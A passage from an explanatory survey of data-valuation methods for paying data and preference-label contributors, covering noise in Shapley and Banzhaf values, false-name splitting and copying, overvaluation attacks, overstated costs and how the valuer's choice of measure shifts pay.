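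MAGIC's high correlations don't solve this, because Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the random choices so that retrained models differed only in their data. They point out that no method can attribute run-to-run variation to the data. With the random choices fixed, a buyer learns an item's effect in one particular run, but has to average over several runs to find its usual effect.

Wang and Jia measured how much this noise affects values by valuing the same labelled images five times, changing only the random choices in training. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Shapley, so an item's rank in one run barely predicted its rank in the next. The correlation for Banzhaf was 0.856.

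Leave-one-out is unstable because it compares only two models. Shapley uses many more but gives some of them far more weight than others. With 20 contributors, the one subset that contains all 19 others counts as much as the 92,378 subsets of nine combined, so one lucky training run can noticeably change a contributor's value. Banzhaf gives all 524,288 subsets the same weight, so the noise can average out.

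Wang and Jia proved that Banzhaf tolerates more noise than any other semivalue before the ranking of two clearly different contributions could reverse. With 20 contributors, Banzhaf tolerates 512 times as much noise as leave-one-out, and Shapley tolerates 13 times as much as leave-one-out. This is a worst-case guarantee that ignores how much computation each method needs. A buyer with enough computing power to train many models for Banzhaf could also repeat the leave-one-out comparison many times and average the results.

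Kwon and Zou responded to noise by putting more weight on small subsets, where one item matters more. They mislabelled 10% of the items in datasets of 200. Adding a mislabelled item to a small subset was clearly worse than adding a correct one, but the difference disappeared in subsets of more than about 150. The drawback for a buyer is that duplicate data looks valuable in small subsets, which is why Beta Shapley gave A and B 8 points each.

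Stable values aren't necessarily accurate. Wang and Jia mislabelled 10% of the items in 13 datasets and counted how many of those items each rule ranked in the bottom tenth. Banzhaf did best on six datasets, Shapley and one version of Beta Shapley on three each, and leave-one-out on one. On one image dataset, only about 22% of the items in Banzhaf's bottom tenth were mislabelled. If each item came from a different worker and a buyer cut pay for the bottom tenth, about 78% of the workers who lost pay would have labelled their item correctly.

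### Valuing a preference label

A preference label affects a chatbot only through the reward model. To measure that effect directly, the buyer would have to retrain the reward model without the label and then use it to retrain the chatbot.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, measure only how each label affects the reward model. They estimate how much the label raises or lowers the model's loss on a separate validation set of labelled comparisons. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the preferred answer, so a label is valuable if it helps the reward model score the preferred answers in the validation set above the rejected ones. The researchers applied this method to an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They compressed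 each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which made it practical to store all the gradients.

The values depend heavily on the validation set. To find labels that favoured long answers, Min and colleagues used comparisons in which the better answer was concise, and they used a different set to find labels that favoured flattery. People who reviewed 100 of the original labels flagged by the method judged 47 to be wrong. A random sample might have contained nearly as many wrong labels, since researchers disagreed with 37% of HH-RLHF labels in the comparison Wu reports.

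In matters of taste, validation labels are somebody's preferences, so "improvement" means closer agreement with whoever labelled the validation set. A careful worker with different tastes can receive a negative value. Gold questions have the same weakness, but contributors paid by measured improvement never see the test items, so they can't give them special attention.

A better reward model doesn't guarantee a better chatbot either. In Wu's experiments, swapping 10% of the labels barely changed the reward model's accuracy, even though such errors shrink the gap between its scores for good and bad answers. A buyer who paid by accuracy would hardly penalise these errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the effect of preference data on the finished model as an open question and notes that outsiders can't check whether commercial models behave as the annotators' instructions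 intended.

The smaller a supplier's share of the labels, the harder its effect is to measure. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, making 25% of the labels random lowered a reward model's accuracy by 3.9 points. If the damage is proportional to the share of random labels, a vendor that supplies 1% of the labels and has its workers click at random would lower accuracy by about 0.16 points. With the same 0.3-point variation between runs, the buyer could detect this by training about 30 reward models with the vendor's labels and 30 with careful labels in their place. Detecting a single worker who clicks at random and supplies 0.1% of the labels would take about 3,000 of each.

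## Splitting and copying data to earn more

Vendor A from the earlier example can earn more under Shapley pay without collecting any new data. A and B hold identical data worth 10 points of accuracy, C holds different data worth 6, and honest submission pays them 5, 5 and 6. Suppose A submits its data again under a second name. The buyer sees three identical datasets, and whichever comes first in the order gets credit for the 10 points. A owns two of the three, so its pay rises from 5 to 6.67, a manipulation gain of 1.33 (6.67/5). B's pay falls to 3.33. C still gets 6 and the buyer still pays 16, so A's extra money comes entirely from B.

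A can add more names, with different results under different rules:

| How the buyer pays | A's total with one name | Two names | Three names | Four names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 5 | 6.67 | 7.50 | 8 |
| Banzhaf | 5 | 5 | 3.75 | 2.50 |
| Banzhaf, rescaled to 16 points | 5 | 5.93 | 5.45 | 4.38 |
| Beta Shapley (α = 4, β = 1), rescaled to 16 points | 5.82 | 8.21 | 9.50 | 10.32 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

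Under Banzhaf, a dataset adds 10 points only to subsets that contain no other copy of it. Those make up half of all subsets when there are two copies and a quarter when there are three. Each of A's two names therefore earns 2.5, and A's total stays at 5. But the vendors' values now add up to only 13.5. If the buyer has promised to pay the full 16 points, it must scale up every payment, which raises A to 5.93 and C to 7.11.

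In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) proved that the Shapley and unscaled Banzhaf patterns hold generally if data has diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing to a set that already contains the original. Under these assumptions, copying never lowers a contributor's total Shapley pay, which rises with more copies towards what the data would be worth alone (10 points for A). Unscaled Banzhaf pay doesn't change with the first copy and falls with later ones. Leave-one-out never rewards a contributor for copying its own data. Slightly altering the copies to avoid detection doesn't help much under the robust rules, as long as the alterations add little value.

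Lee and colleagues point out that these results don't cover people who copy someone else's data. If a newcomer submits a copy of C's data, the newcomer and C each earn 3 points under Banzhaf. Under leave-one-out, the newcomer earns nothing and C loses all its pay, because the buyer could drop either dataset without losing accuracy.

Copying also works against simpler rules such as payment per item, where a buyer pays twice for data submitted twice. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) notes that duplicates can raise more complex data values calculated without a test set.

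### Early defences against copying

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar recognised this problem in *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), which designs a market where sellers would earn Shapley values. They proposed reducing each seller's value according to how similar its data is to everyone else's. In one version, each other identical dataset on the market halves a seller's pay. A and B then get 2.5 points each if they are honest. If A adds a copy, its two names get 0.83 each, so its total falls to 1.67.

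This protection also reduces what honest sellers earn. A and B lose half their income because they happen to hold the same data, and 5 of the 16 points go to nobody. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) adds that a spiteful seller can exploit the penalty. A's copy lowers A's earnings by 0.83 points and B's by 1.67, a loss A might accept if the two are competing for the next contract.

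Agarwal and colleagues also proved that a buyer who can't tell who owns each account can't always pay out the data's full value, treat identical accounts equally, and keep sellers from gaining by copying their data. Suppose three accounts submit identical data, and the buyer can't tell whether they belong to three sellers or whether two belong to A and one to B. If the buyer pays out the full value and treats the accounts equally, each gets a third. A seller with two of the accounts then earns two-thirds instead of the half it would get with one account.

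Other designs have different drawbacks. Han and colleagues propose a "Robust Shapley value" that gives small subsets less weight. It pays A 3.33 points whether A uses one name or two, but it leaves 4.33 of the 16 points unpaid when everyone is honest. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes the similarity penalty as a heuristic and proposes another mechanism. According to Falconer and colleagues, that mechanism requires every seller to have its own prediction task, which a labelling vendor normally wouldn't have.

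Falconer and colleagues propose a remedy that uses ideas from causal inference to change how the buyer simulates the absence of a seller's data. They developed it for forecasting markets in which each seller supplies a different measurement, such as readings that help predict wind power. Contributors of preference data instead supply more examples of the same kind, so the remedy doesn't carry over directly.

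### Splitting without copying

A contributor can also gain by dividing its data among several names without duplicating any of it. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example with two vendors whose datasets are worth 1 together and nothing separately. This could happen if a model needs three skills to pass the buyer's test, and vendor D's data teaches two of them and vendor E's the third. The Shapley value gives D and E 1/2 each.

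D now submits the data for its two skills under separate names. The model needs all three datasets, so each has a Shapley share of 1/3. D collects 2/3 and E gets 1/3, although the buyer receives the same data as before.

This example proves that no rule can pay every submitted identity its exact Shapley value and also make false names unprofitable. Any rule that pays exact Shapley values must pay D 1/2 before the split and 1/3 to each of D's two names after it, so D gains 1/6 by splitting.

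One counterexample is enough because requiring exact Shapley values determines every payment. The buyer can therefore avoid the theorem's result by using another rule, such as unscaled Banzhaf, which pays 1/2 to D whether or not it splits in two. The buyer can also calculate Shapley values for something other than accounts, such as true owners or single items.

The example extends to *n* vendors whose datasets are all indispensable. Each honest vendor earns 1/*n*. If one splits into *k* names, there are *n* + *k* − 1 indispensable datasets, and the vendor owns *k* of them. Its manipulation gain is

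$$\frac{k/(n+k-1)}{1/n} = \frac{nk}{n+k-1}$$

With two vendors and two names, the gain is a factor of 4/3. With 20 vendors and three names it is about 2.7, and it approaches *k* as the number of vendors grows. These figures assume the extreme case where the buyer needs every vendor, but a buyer can usually do without any one of them. Splitting gains nothing if the datasets' contributions simply add up, as C's does with A's or B's.

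### When data has diminishing returns

Datasets don't have to be indispensable for splitting to pay. Lee and colleagues call this manipulation a shell company attack and give a condition under which it works. They assume that everyone's data comes from the same source, so that the model's average performance, $\bar U(s)$, depends only on the number of items, *s*. Splitting then raises a vendor's expected Shapley pay if

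$$\bar U(s+3)-\bar U(s) > 3\left[\bar U(s+2)-\bar U(s+1)\right]$$

In words, three added items must together help more than three times as much as the second one does. This holds if each additional item helps less than the one before and the decline slows. Suppose four batches of data raise accuracy by 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points in turn, whatever order the buyer adds them in. Two vendors with two batches each would both earn 9.38 points. If one of them registers its batches under separate names, its total rises to 10 and the other vendor's pay falls to 8.75. The gain is only about 7%, but machine learning models often improve roughly this way as they get more data, so the opportunity to gain by splitting is probably common.

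The Faithful Group Shapley Value removes this opportunity by calculating the Shapley value of each item and paying each vendor the sum for its items. In the example, each batch is worth 4.69 points, so a vendor with two batches earns 9.38 however many names it uses. Lee and colleagues proved that this is the only method that satisfies group versions of the four Shapley axioms and a fifth axiom, faithfulness, under which a vendor's value can't depend on how other vendors divide up their data.

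The researchers tested the method on royalties for image generation. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on 30 logo images from each of four brands, then split Google's and Sprite's images into sets of 20 and 10. Under an existing royalty scheme that treats each set as one player, the split substantially raised both brands' total shares. Both brands earned more than Vodafone from images generated with the prompt "A logo by Vodafone". The shares stayed stable when the researchers added up the values of single images instead.

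Lee and colleagues' approximation for valuing every item needs a number of model evaluations that grows roughly in proportion to the number of items. That is fewer than older methods need, but still far too many for a buyer who has a million labels and has to train a model for each evaluation. The buyer also has to decide what counts as an item. If workers could submit one long conversation as three short ones, they could split the items themselves instead.

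The method isn't designed to stop copying. If each dataset in the A, B and C example is one item and A submits its item twice, A owns two of three identical items and earns 6.67, even if it submits both under its own name. A reworded copy that adds nothing to what the model learns has the same effect, because the method still counts it as a separate item. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first, but call this an ad hoc remedy. They say it is an open problem to defend against both copying and splitting at once for any utility function.

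### Grouping similar items

Burnat and Davidson try to build the removal of duplicates into the payment rule. They call their design a quotient mechanism, and it works as follows:

1. The buyer compares the submitted items and links any two that look like versions of the same thing. The evidence can be a shared source or a high similarity score.
2. Linked items form a group, including items linked only through a chain of others.
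3. The buyer limits each group's influence on the model, for example by keeping only one of several identical items.
4. It calculates Shapley or Banzhaf values for the groups instead of the accounts.
5. It divides each group's pay among the accounts that contributed to it.

If all of a contributor's copies end up in the same group as the original, they don't change the group's value. Burnat and Davidson proved that the contributor then gains nothing by using false names, provided that step 5 gives it the same total share of each group however many names it uses.

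They tested this on a benchmark called DataMarket-Gym. In the main experiment, eight simulated providers each supplied 60 examples for a simple classification task, and the buyer measured accuracy on separate examples. One provider cheated, and the table gives its average manipulation gain over 50 runs. The similarity method linked items with a similarity score of at least 0.99 out of 1.

| Manipulation | Equal pay per item | Shapley, by account | Banzhaf, by account | Shapley, by similarity group | Shapley, by true owner |
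|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting data among three names | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies under false names | 1.77 | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Slightly altered copies under false names | 1.77 | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Grouping by similarity cut the gain from copying from 1.74 to 0.96, so the cheater did slightly worse than an honest provider. The gain from pure splits stayed at about 1.6 because the items under the cheater's different names weren't unusually similar, so grouping didn't link the accounts. This gain was removed only when the true owner of each account was known.

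Splitting raised the cheater's earnings by less than the formula for indispensable datasets predicts. With two, three and four names, the cheater earned 1.37, 1.60 and 1.78 times as much as with one, while the formula gives 1.78, 2.40 and 2.91 for eight providers. The simulated providers could partly replace one another, so each had less bargaining power than D had over E.

Banzhaf did well here even without grouping, but the benchmark includes only unscaled values. Rescaling can make false names profitable again, as it did for A.

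The 0.96 figure is encouraging for a buyer whose contributors all supply different data, but less useful when honest contributors overlap. In the A, B and C example, A's two submissions and B's dataset would all fall into one group worth 10 points. If the buyer divided those points equally among the three accounts, as in the main experiment, A would again get 6.67.

The altered copies in the benchmark were also easy to recognise, because the researchers made them by adding only a little random noise to the numbers that represent each item. A contributor with a chatbot can change an answer far more by rewording it, and the experiment doesn't show whether similarity scores would detect that.

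Two careful workers who judge the same pair of answers and agree will submit identical preference labels. Linking those labels would treat the second worker's independent judgement as a copy, even though buyers often pay for several judgements of a pair because one could be wrong.

Finally, the mechanism protects payments but may not protect the final model. Copied items still get extra weight if the developer trains it on all the raw submissions.

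### Groups that are too loose

A buyer who worries about altered copies may group items more readily, which can make false names more profitable than they would be without grouping. Suppose two vendors hold different datasets worth 10 points each, and the buyer mistakenly puts all their data into one group. The buyer divides the group's 20 points equally among its accounts, so each vendor gets 10. If one vendor splits its data among three names, it holds three of the four accounts and collects 15 points. Without grouping, the split would have gained it nothing, because the two datasets' contributions simply add up.

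The same thing happened in the benchmark, where lowering the similarity threshold from 0.99 to 0.85 raised pure splitting's gain to 1.84, compared with 1.60 without any grouping.

Burnat and Davidson then started with perfect knowledge of ownership and added errors, in a test where the cheater used altered copies. The cheater's gain was 1.71 without grouping and 0.96 with error-free grouping. Missing 40% of the true links raised the gain only to 1.13, while adding false links between 20% of unrelated items raised it to 1.89, and 40% raised it to 2.46. With equal sharing inside groups, missing some copies is therefore safer than linking unrelated contributors.

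Dividing a group's pay according to how many distinct items each account owns reduces the damage. In a separate set of runs with 20% false links, this lowered the gain from 1.80 to 1.38. But the buyer then needs a rule for who owns an item that several accounts submitted. If the first account to submit it counts as the owner, a thief who submits it before the original contributor can take that contributor's pay.

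The right threshold also varies with the type of data. On film reviews, thresholds from 0.78 to 0.90 almost eliminated the gain from altered copies, while 0.95 let most of them through and left the gain at 1.92. On a set of photographs, 0.95 worked well and anything up to 0.75 was too loose. Burnat and Davidson propose estimating a safe range beforehand from how similar honest items are to each other and to altered copies. Their prediction for the photographs, made before they ran the attack, was correct. But the method relies on knowing roughly how cheaters will alter their copies, and cheaters can change their technique.

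For Shapley pay, Burnat and Davidson suggest combining the two defences. The buyer would first group similar items, then value each group and pay each vendor the sum of its groups' values. Grouping would counter copying, and paying the sum would counter splitting. This works if each group has a clear owner, but the buyer would still need a rule for dividing the payment when a group has several owners.

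### Identity checks and account costs

A buyer who knows which accounts belong to the same owner can value each owner's data as a whole, which makes splitting pointless. Burnat and Davidson list several sources of evidence that accounts share an owner, including links between accounts, patterns of behaviour, licence records and formal identity checks. They also cite a 2002 argument by the computer scientist John Douceur that, without a trusted authority or some scarce resource, a distributed system can't prevent people from creating multiple identities.

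These checks are probably practical for a developer with a dozen large vendors, since it signs contracts with them and can ask who owns each one. They are harder on an open platform, where closely related internet addresses, like those Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, could mean that one person runs several accounts or that several people share a network. Identity checks also reduce contributors' privacy, and they don't stop someone from submitting data in a friend's name.

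The alternative is to make each account expensive. Each new name adds less to a contributor's pay than the one before, so any fixed cost per account eventually makes adding another unprofitable. Under Shapley pay, A's second name adds 1.67 points, its third 0.83 and its fourth 0.50. If a point is worth $1,000 and an account costs $600, A stops at three names. An account would have to cost more than $1,667, a third of A's honest pay, to deter A from adding even a second name. Honest newcomers would have to pay this too, because the buyer can't tell which accounts are extras.

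A low fee can leave everyone worse off. Suppose each account costs $250, and B responds to A's false names by adding its own. Once both have ten accounts, neither gains by adding or dropping any. They split the $10,000 equally, as they would with one account each, but each has spent $2,500 on accounts and nets $2,500 instead of $4,750.

Contests with prizes for the top ranks have a similar weakness. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, applied the prize schedule of a real $20,000 programming contest to the recorded results from one of its tracks. The winner of one period could have taken both first and second prize by entering under two names, earning $9,600 instead of $6,000. The researchers calculated what the rules allowed and don't claim that anyone did this.

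Under one recommended rule, using extra names does not change what a contributor earns. In the contests studied, each accepted entry becomes the new public best, and its contributor is paid according to how far it moved the score. Splitting one improvement into two steps earns the same total, and resubmitting the current best earns nothing.

A data buyer could similarly pay for the improvement each dataset brings when it arrives. If A comes first, it gets 10 points, and its second name gets nothing. But B also gets nothing for identical data because it came later. In the example with three skills, whoever supplies the last missing dataset collects everything, so D and E would both want to wait. Vendors would no longer earn more by using false names, but they would compete over timing.

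The rule also depends on exact scores. Zanolini and Le proved, under standard assumptions about random error, that if scores are noisy, any rule that rewards real improvements and never takes money back will on average pay something for useless submissions. A contributor can exploit this by submitting repeatedly, under one name or many. Zanolini and Le propose charging a fee for each submission that at least equals the average payment a useless submission would get by chance. To set that fee, a data buyer would need a reliable estimate of the noise in its scores, and retrained models vary enough from run to run that the fee could exceed what a small contributor's data is worth.

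## Altering data, stated costs or the evaluation to earn more

A vendor with one account and no duplicate data can still raise its pay if the valuation depends on something it controls. For example, it might train part of the model itself, alter its examples before delivery or state its own costs. The buyer can also influence the valuation, because it chooses how to measure improvement.

### False data during valuation

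In federated learning, data owners send a server updates to the shared model instead of their data. To calculate leave-one-out or Shapley values, the server also needs models trained on parts of the data, which it has to ask the owners to help train. An owner can therefore use its real data for the main model and different data for the valuation. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to study this.

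Suppose a hospital has two blocks of records, and the full model is 90% accurate. Without the first block it would be 89% accurate, and without the second 88%. If the server pays the leave-one-out value of each block, the hospital earns 1 + 2 = 3 points. But when the server requests a model without one block, the hospital can train on deliberately bad data instead of the other block. If accuracy drops to 60% each time, the hospital earns 30 + 30 = 60 points, a manipulation gain of 60 / 3 = 20. The full model is unchanged, and the server never receives the records.

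The same trick can work on many rules that satisfy the linearity axiom, including Shapley and Banzhaf. Under any linear rule, an owner's value is a weighted sum of the scores of all the models:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \beta_i(S)\,U(S)$$

The weight $\beta_i(S)$ is positive for some subsets and negative for others. The owner gains by making a model better where the weight is positive, or worse where it is negative.

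Zheng and colleagues tested this with three owners who held 11 or 12 blocks of data between them. One owner, chosen at random, cheated in each run. The table gives the manipulation gains:

| Rule | Rental listings (different flats, same facts) | Bank customers (same people, different facts) | Health records (different people and facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 534 | 56 | 98 |
| Banzhaf | 4.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
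| Shapley, added up over blocks | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Beta Shapley (α = 4, β = 1) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Truth-Shapley | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The largest leave-one-out gain was 534-fold (53,265%), which is less than three orders of magnitude. The paper describes it as four, but that is true only of the percentage. The gain is so large mainly because the honest value was close to zero, at about 0.004, and the cheater raised it to about 2.

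False reports also mislead a buyer about which data to keep. With the rental listings, a model trained on the two blocks with the highest Shapley values was 89.9% accurate when everyone was honest and 83.5% accurate after the attack.

As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose Truth-Shapley, which bases an owner's total pay only on models to which each owner contributes all its data or none. An owner can't affect the models trained without its data, and a higher score for the models it helps train never lowers its pay, so it has no reason to use anything but its best data. The totals are ordinary Shapley values with each owner as one player, and a second Shapley calculation divides each total among the owner's blocks of data.

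This rule keeps the efficiency and linearity axioms. The dummy player and symmetry axioms hold between owners and between blocks of the same owner, but not between blocks of different owners. Zheng and colleagues proved that no other rule satisfies all these conditions. Their proof that honesty is the best choice assumes that owners believe their real data will produce the best model, so it doesn't cover anyone who wants to sabotage the model.

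Truth-Shapley treats each owner as one player, so an owner can gain by registering as several, as Lee and colleagues' work on splitting makes clear. Lee and colleagues prevent this by adding up the values of individual items, but false reports can exploit this kind of Shapley pay. A server that can't see the data or verify who owns each account is vulnerable to gaming under either rule.

A vendor that hands over its files can't make false reports during valuation, because the buyer retrains the models on those files itself. Developers normally receive preference labels this way, so false reporting is mostly a problem in federated projects.

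### Examples altered before delivery

Vendors that hand over files can still change their contents. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng et al., 2024) studied a developer who regularly updates a model and pays for the 100 training examples with the most influence on each test item. One provider, with at most 3.5% of the data, made small changes to real examples before submitting them. It never saw the developer's training data, test items or influence scores.

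| What the provider had access to | Share of pay, compared with honest submission |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the type of data and the training method | 2.1 to 4.6 times |
| Answers from the previous version of the model | 1.9 to 6.4 times |
| Neither (random changes of similar size) | 1.0 to 1.3 times |

In the most successful case, the provider's share of all payments rose from 1% to 6.3%. Most of the tests involved image classifiers, but the provider also multiplied its share by 2.6 in a test on a small text generator trained on Shakespeare.

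Influence methods tend to rate unusual examples as influential because an example that surprises the model usually has a large gradient, and the influence formula multiplies by that gradient. Paying only for the top 100 examples increases the reward for extreme scores.

These gains probably overstate the danger for preference labels, because the models were small and a worker who only chooses between two answers can't make subtle changes to that choice. Contributors who write prompts, answers or critiques have much more room to make such changes. A developer can restrict access to an unreleased model, but anyone can query a public chatbot.

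It is hard to guarantee that small changes to the data won't affect pay. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) derives limits on how much influence scores can change when the training data shift. But with a simple measure of distance, it could not certify that the ranking of any pair of examples was stable.

Participants in federated learning can also alter their data to raise their measured contribution. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) had one of ten participants add a small number of artificial examples to its real data, including when training the main model. This participant ranked last in measured contribution when it was honest. With the artificial examples, it ranked between second and seventh across nine combinations of image dataset and model. Participants that already ranked high gained little.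 A standard filter for unusual updates detected the cheater less often than random guessing would have.

Gao and colleagues adapted Wang and colleagues' two methods to this setting. Those methods raised a last-place participant only to sixth or eighth, while Gao and colleagues' own method raised it to fourth. Changes that make single examples look influential don't necessarily make a participant's whole update look useful.

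This participant may not have cheated in every case. Its artificial examples covered categories that were rare or missing in its real data, and adding such examples can help a model. The change in the shared model's accuracy ranged from a 7-point rise to a 4-point fall, though some of that could be chance. The participant may have earned part of its promotion where accuracy rose by 7 points, but the server also gave it more credit where accuracy fell.

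A contributor who knows what the buyer's test contains can supply data that resemble it. Suppose 80% of the test items are coding questions, but coding makes up only 20% of what users ask. A vendor can supply data that improve either the chatbot's coding answers or its other answers by 10 points. The coding data raise the test score by 8 points and improve the average answer to users by 2. The other data raise the test score by 2 points and improve the average answer by 8. The vendor therefore earns four times as much for the coding data, even though they help users only a quarter as much.

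*Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2025 study of language models by Mizrahi and colleagues, which found that choosing training data to match certain benchmarks raised scores on those benchmarks but significantly lowered performance on other tasks. A buyer can reduce a vendor's incentive to match data to its test by keeping the test secret and drawing the items from real use. But a vendor that sells many batches may still work out what the test contains from which batches earn the most.

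### Overstated costs

In some proposed data markets, sellers state their cost of supplying data, and the buyer uses those figures to decide how much to buy from each. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) showed that paying sellers by leave-one-out or Shapley value gives them a reason to misstate their costs.

Suppose vendors G and H sell similar data. In thousands of dollars, *Q* units in total are worth 12*Q* − *Q*²/2 to the buyer, and supplying *x* units really costs either vendor *x*²/2. The buyer takes the amounts that maximise this value minus the stated costs. H is honest, while G either tells the truth or states double its real cost:

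| | G is honest | G doubles its stated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Units bought from G | 4 | 2.4 |
| Units bought from H | 4 | 4.8 |
| Value to the buyer | $64,000 | $60,480 |
| G's real cost | $8,000 | $2,880 |
| G's leave-one-out pay | $10,000 | $6,480 |
| **G's profit under leave-one-out** | **$2,000** | **$3,600** |
| G's VCG pay | $20,000 | $12,960 |
| **G's profit under VCG** | **$12,000** | **$10,080** |

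Doubling its stated cost saves G $5,120 in real costs and reduces its leave-one-out pay by only $3,520. G's pay falls by less than its costs because the buyer takes more units from H. Those units keep the total value high, and G gets credit for that without bearing H's extra cost.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule corrects this by subtracting H's costs from the buyer's value and paying G the difference that G's presence makes to the result, so lying lowers G's profit. Another truthful rule, named after the economist Roger Myerson, pays sellers their stated cost plus an amount that cancels any gain from overstating it. Fan and colleagues proved that the two rules pay the same if nothing restricts how much the buyer can take from each seller.

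Both use the same idea. When a buyer needs only one of two equally good datasets, it buys from the seller with the lower stated cost and pays the other seller's stated cost. If the sellers state their real costs of $3,000 and $5,000, the cheaper seller receives $5,000. It would still receive $5,000 if it stated $4,000, and it would lose the sale if it stated $6,000.

Under Shapley pay, sellers can gain by misstating their costs in either direction. In the example, G would do best to understate its cost by about 6%. Fan and colleagues simulated a market with three sellers and a buyer who wanted to estimate an average. In that market, a seller with a true cost of 5 did best by overstating it, reporting 8 under Shapley and 9 under leave-one-out. The false report under Shapley raised the sum of the buyer's error and the sellers' costs by about 8%.

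Truthful rules can be expensive. VCG pays G twice as much as leave-one-out does when G is honest. Fan and colleagues proved that Myerson's rule is the cheapest one that keeps sellers honest and covers their costs. In the earlier example, where D's and E's data were worth 1 together and nothing separately, VCG would pay each vendor almost 1 if their costs were small, so the buyer would spend nearly twice what the data are worth. D could also almost double its pay by putting its two skills under separate names. Fan and colleagues offer no solution that protects the buyer in such cases.

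They also proved that if the buyer's valuation is private too, no rule can guarantee all four things a market needs: honest statements, efficient purchases, no losses for participants, and enough money from buyers to pay the sellers.

VCG and Myerson payments give sellers an incentive to report their costs truthfully, but not their data. *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auction that also accounts for data quality and measured contribution. However, its printed formula pays the lowest winning bid, while truthful bidding requires paying the highest.

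### When the buyer chooses the measure

Even if every contributor is honest, whoever runs the valuation can shift pay between them. Diehl and Wilson examined three kinds of choice, each with several equally defensible options.

How the buyer scores models trained on very little data affects Shapley pay. In the example where A and B hold identical data worth 10 points and C holds different data worth 6, suppose the buyer decides that a model trained on a single vendor's data is too poor to count. C's pay rises from 6 to 7.33, and A's and B's each fall from 5 to 4.33, even though the full model is unchanged.

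The scale of the score also affects pay. Suppose A, B and C supply data for a model that predicts prices. Its typical error is $10 without any data, $4 with data from A, B or both, $7 with C's alone, and $1 with C's plus data from A, B or both. The buyer divides $99,000 by Shapley value. If it measures improvement by the fall in the typical error, each vendor gets $33,000. If it uses the fall in the squared error, A and B get $36,000 each and C gets $27,000. Both measures always agree on which of two models is better, so the goal of choosing the best model doesn't determine which measure to use for pay.

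The buyer must also decide how to weigh different mistakes. To value the data, a bank must put a number on how much worse it is to approve a bad loan than to refuse a good one, even though it may not know exactly.

Diehl and Wilson measured the effects on five real datasets, treating each item as a separate contributor and comparing the versions of the measure that were most and least favourable to it. In a credit dataset, changing how small subsets were treated shifted the median item's Shapley pay by about five times the average payment, and some items' pay by up to 15 times that average. Across all the datasets and choices, 2% to 5% of items fell in the bottom tenth, which a buyer might discard, under some versions of the measure but not others.

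A vendor with thousands of items could have steadier pay if gains and losses across them cancelled out. But when the researchers valued random groups containing a tenth of the data, they found that a biased valuer could still favour whole groups.

Changing the valuation rule only partly solves this. Banzhaf values give little weight to small subsets, so their rankings were comparatively stable when the treatment of those subsets changed. Under the other two kinds of choice, Banzhaf rankings were about as unstable as Shapley rankings. Leave-one-out ignores small subsets altogether, and changing the scale can alter its amounts but not its rankings.

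A valuer can often find a measure that favours a particular vendor at little extra cost, because most of the expense is in training the models. Once the models are trained, the valuer can score them in many ways and report the version it prefers. An honest valuer still has to choose a version, and the theory doesn't determine which is right.

Contributors can protect themselves by insisting that the buyer commit to a measure before anyone submits data. They can also ask to see what they would be paid under a few reasonable alternative measures. Diehl and Wilson suggest agreed specifications, traceable records of how the valuer calculated the scores, and industry-specific standards. The buyer would do better to publish the scoring rule but leave the test items with a third party, because publishing the items would encourage vendors to tailor their data to them.

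### Paying for a dataset's relation to other datasets

A buyer can do without a test set by comparing each vendor's data with everyone else's. Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, extend peer prediction from single answers to whole datasets. The buyer first defines the unknown quantity it wants to learn, θ, such as which of two chatbots users prefer. It then works out what each dataset implies about θ and gives vendor *i* the score

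$$s_i = \log \sum_{\theta} \frac{p(\theta \mid D_i)\,p(\theta \mid D_{-i})}{p(\theta)}$$

where $D_i$ is the vendor's dataset and $D_{-i}$ is everyone else's data. The score is high if both point to the same conclusion. On average, it equals the mutual information between them.

Suppose that, before any data come in, users are equally likely to prefer either of two chatbots. A vendor's real data imply an 80% chance that they prefer the first, and everyone else's data will imply a 90% chance for one or the other. An honest vendor expects a score of 0.12. If it doctors its data to imply 99%, it scores more when the other data also favor the first chatbot but loses much more when they don't, so its expected score falls to 0.03.

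Chen, Shen and Zheng proved that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, but a vendor may earn just as much by lying, as it would under a flat fee. They therefore look for a stronger property, called sensitivity, under which a vendor earns less if its false data would change what the buyer concludes about θ. If θ has a limited number of possible values, this holds when the other vendors supply enough informative data. It can fail when θ is continuous. For instance, if the buyer is estimating the average of a bell curve whose spread it already knows, the rule penalises vendors for duplicating or withholding data but may not penalise other changes.

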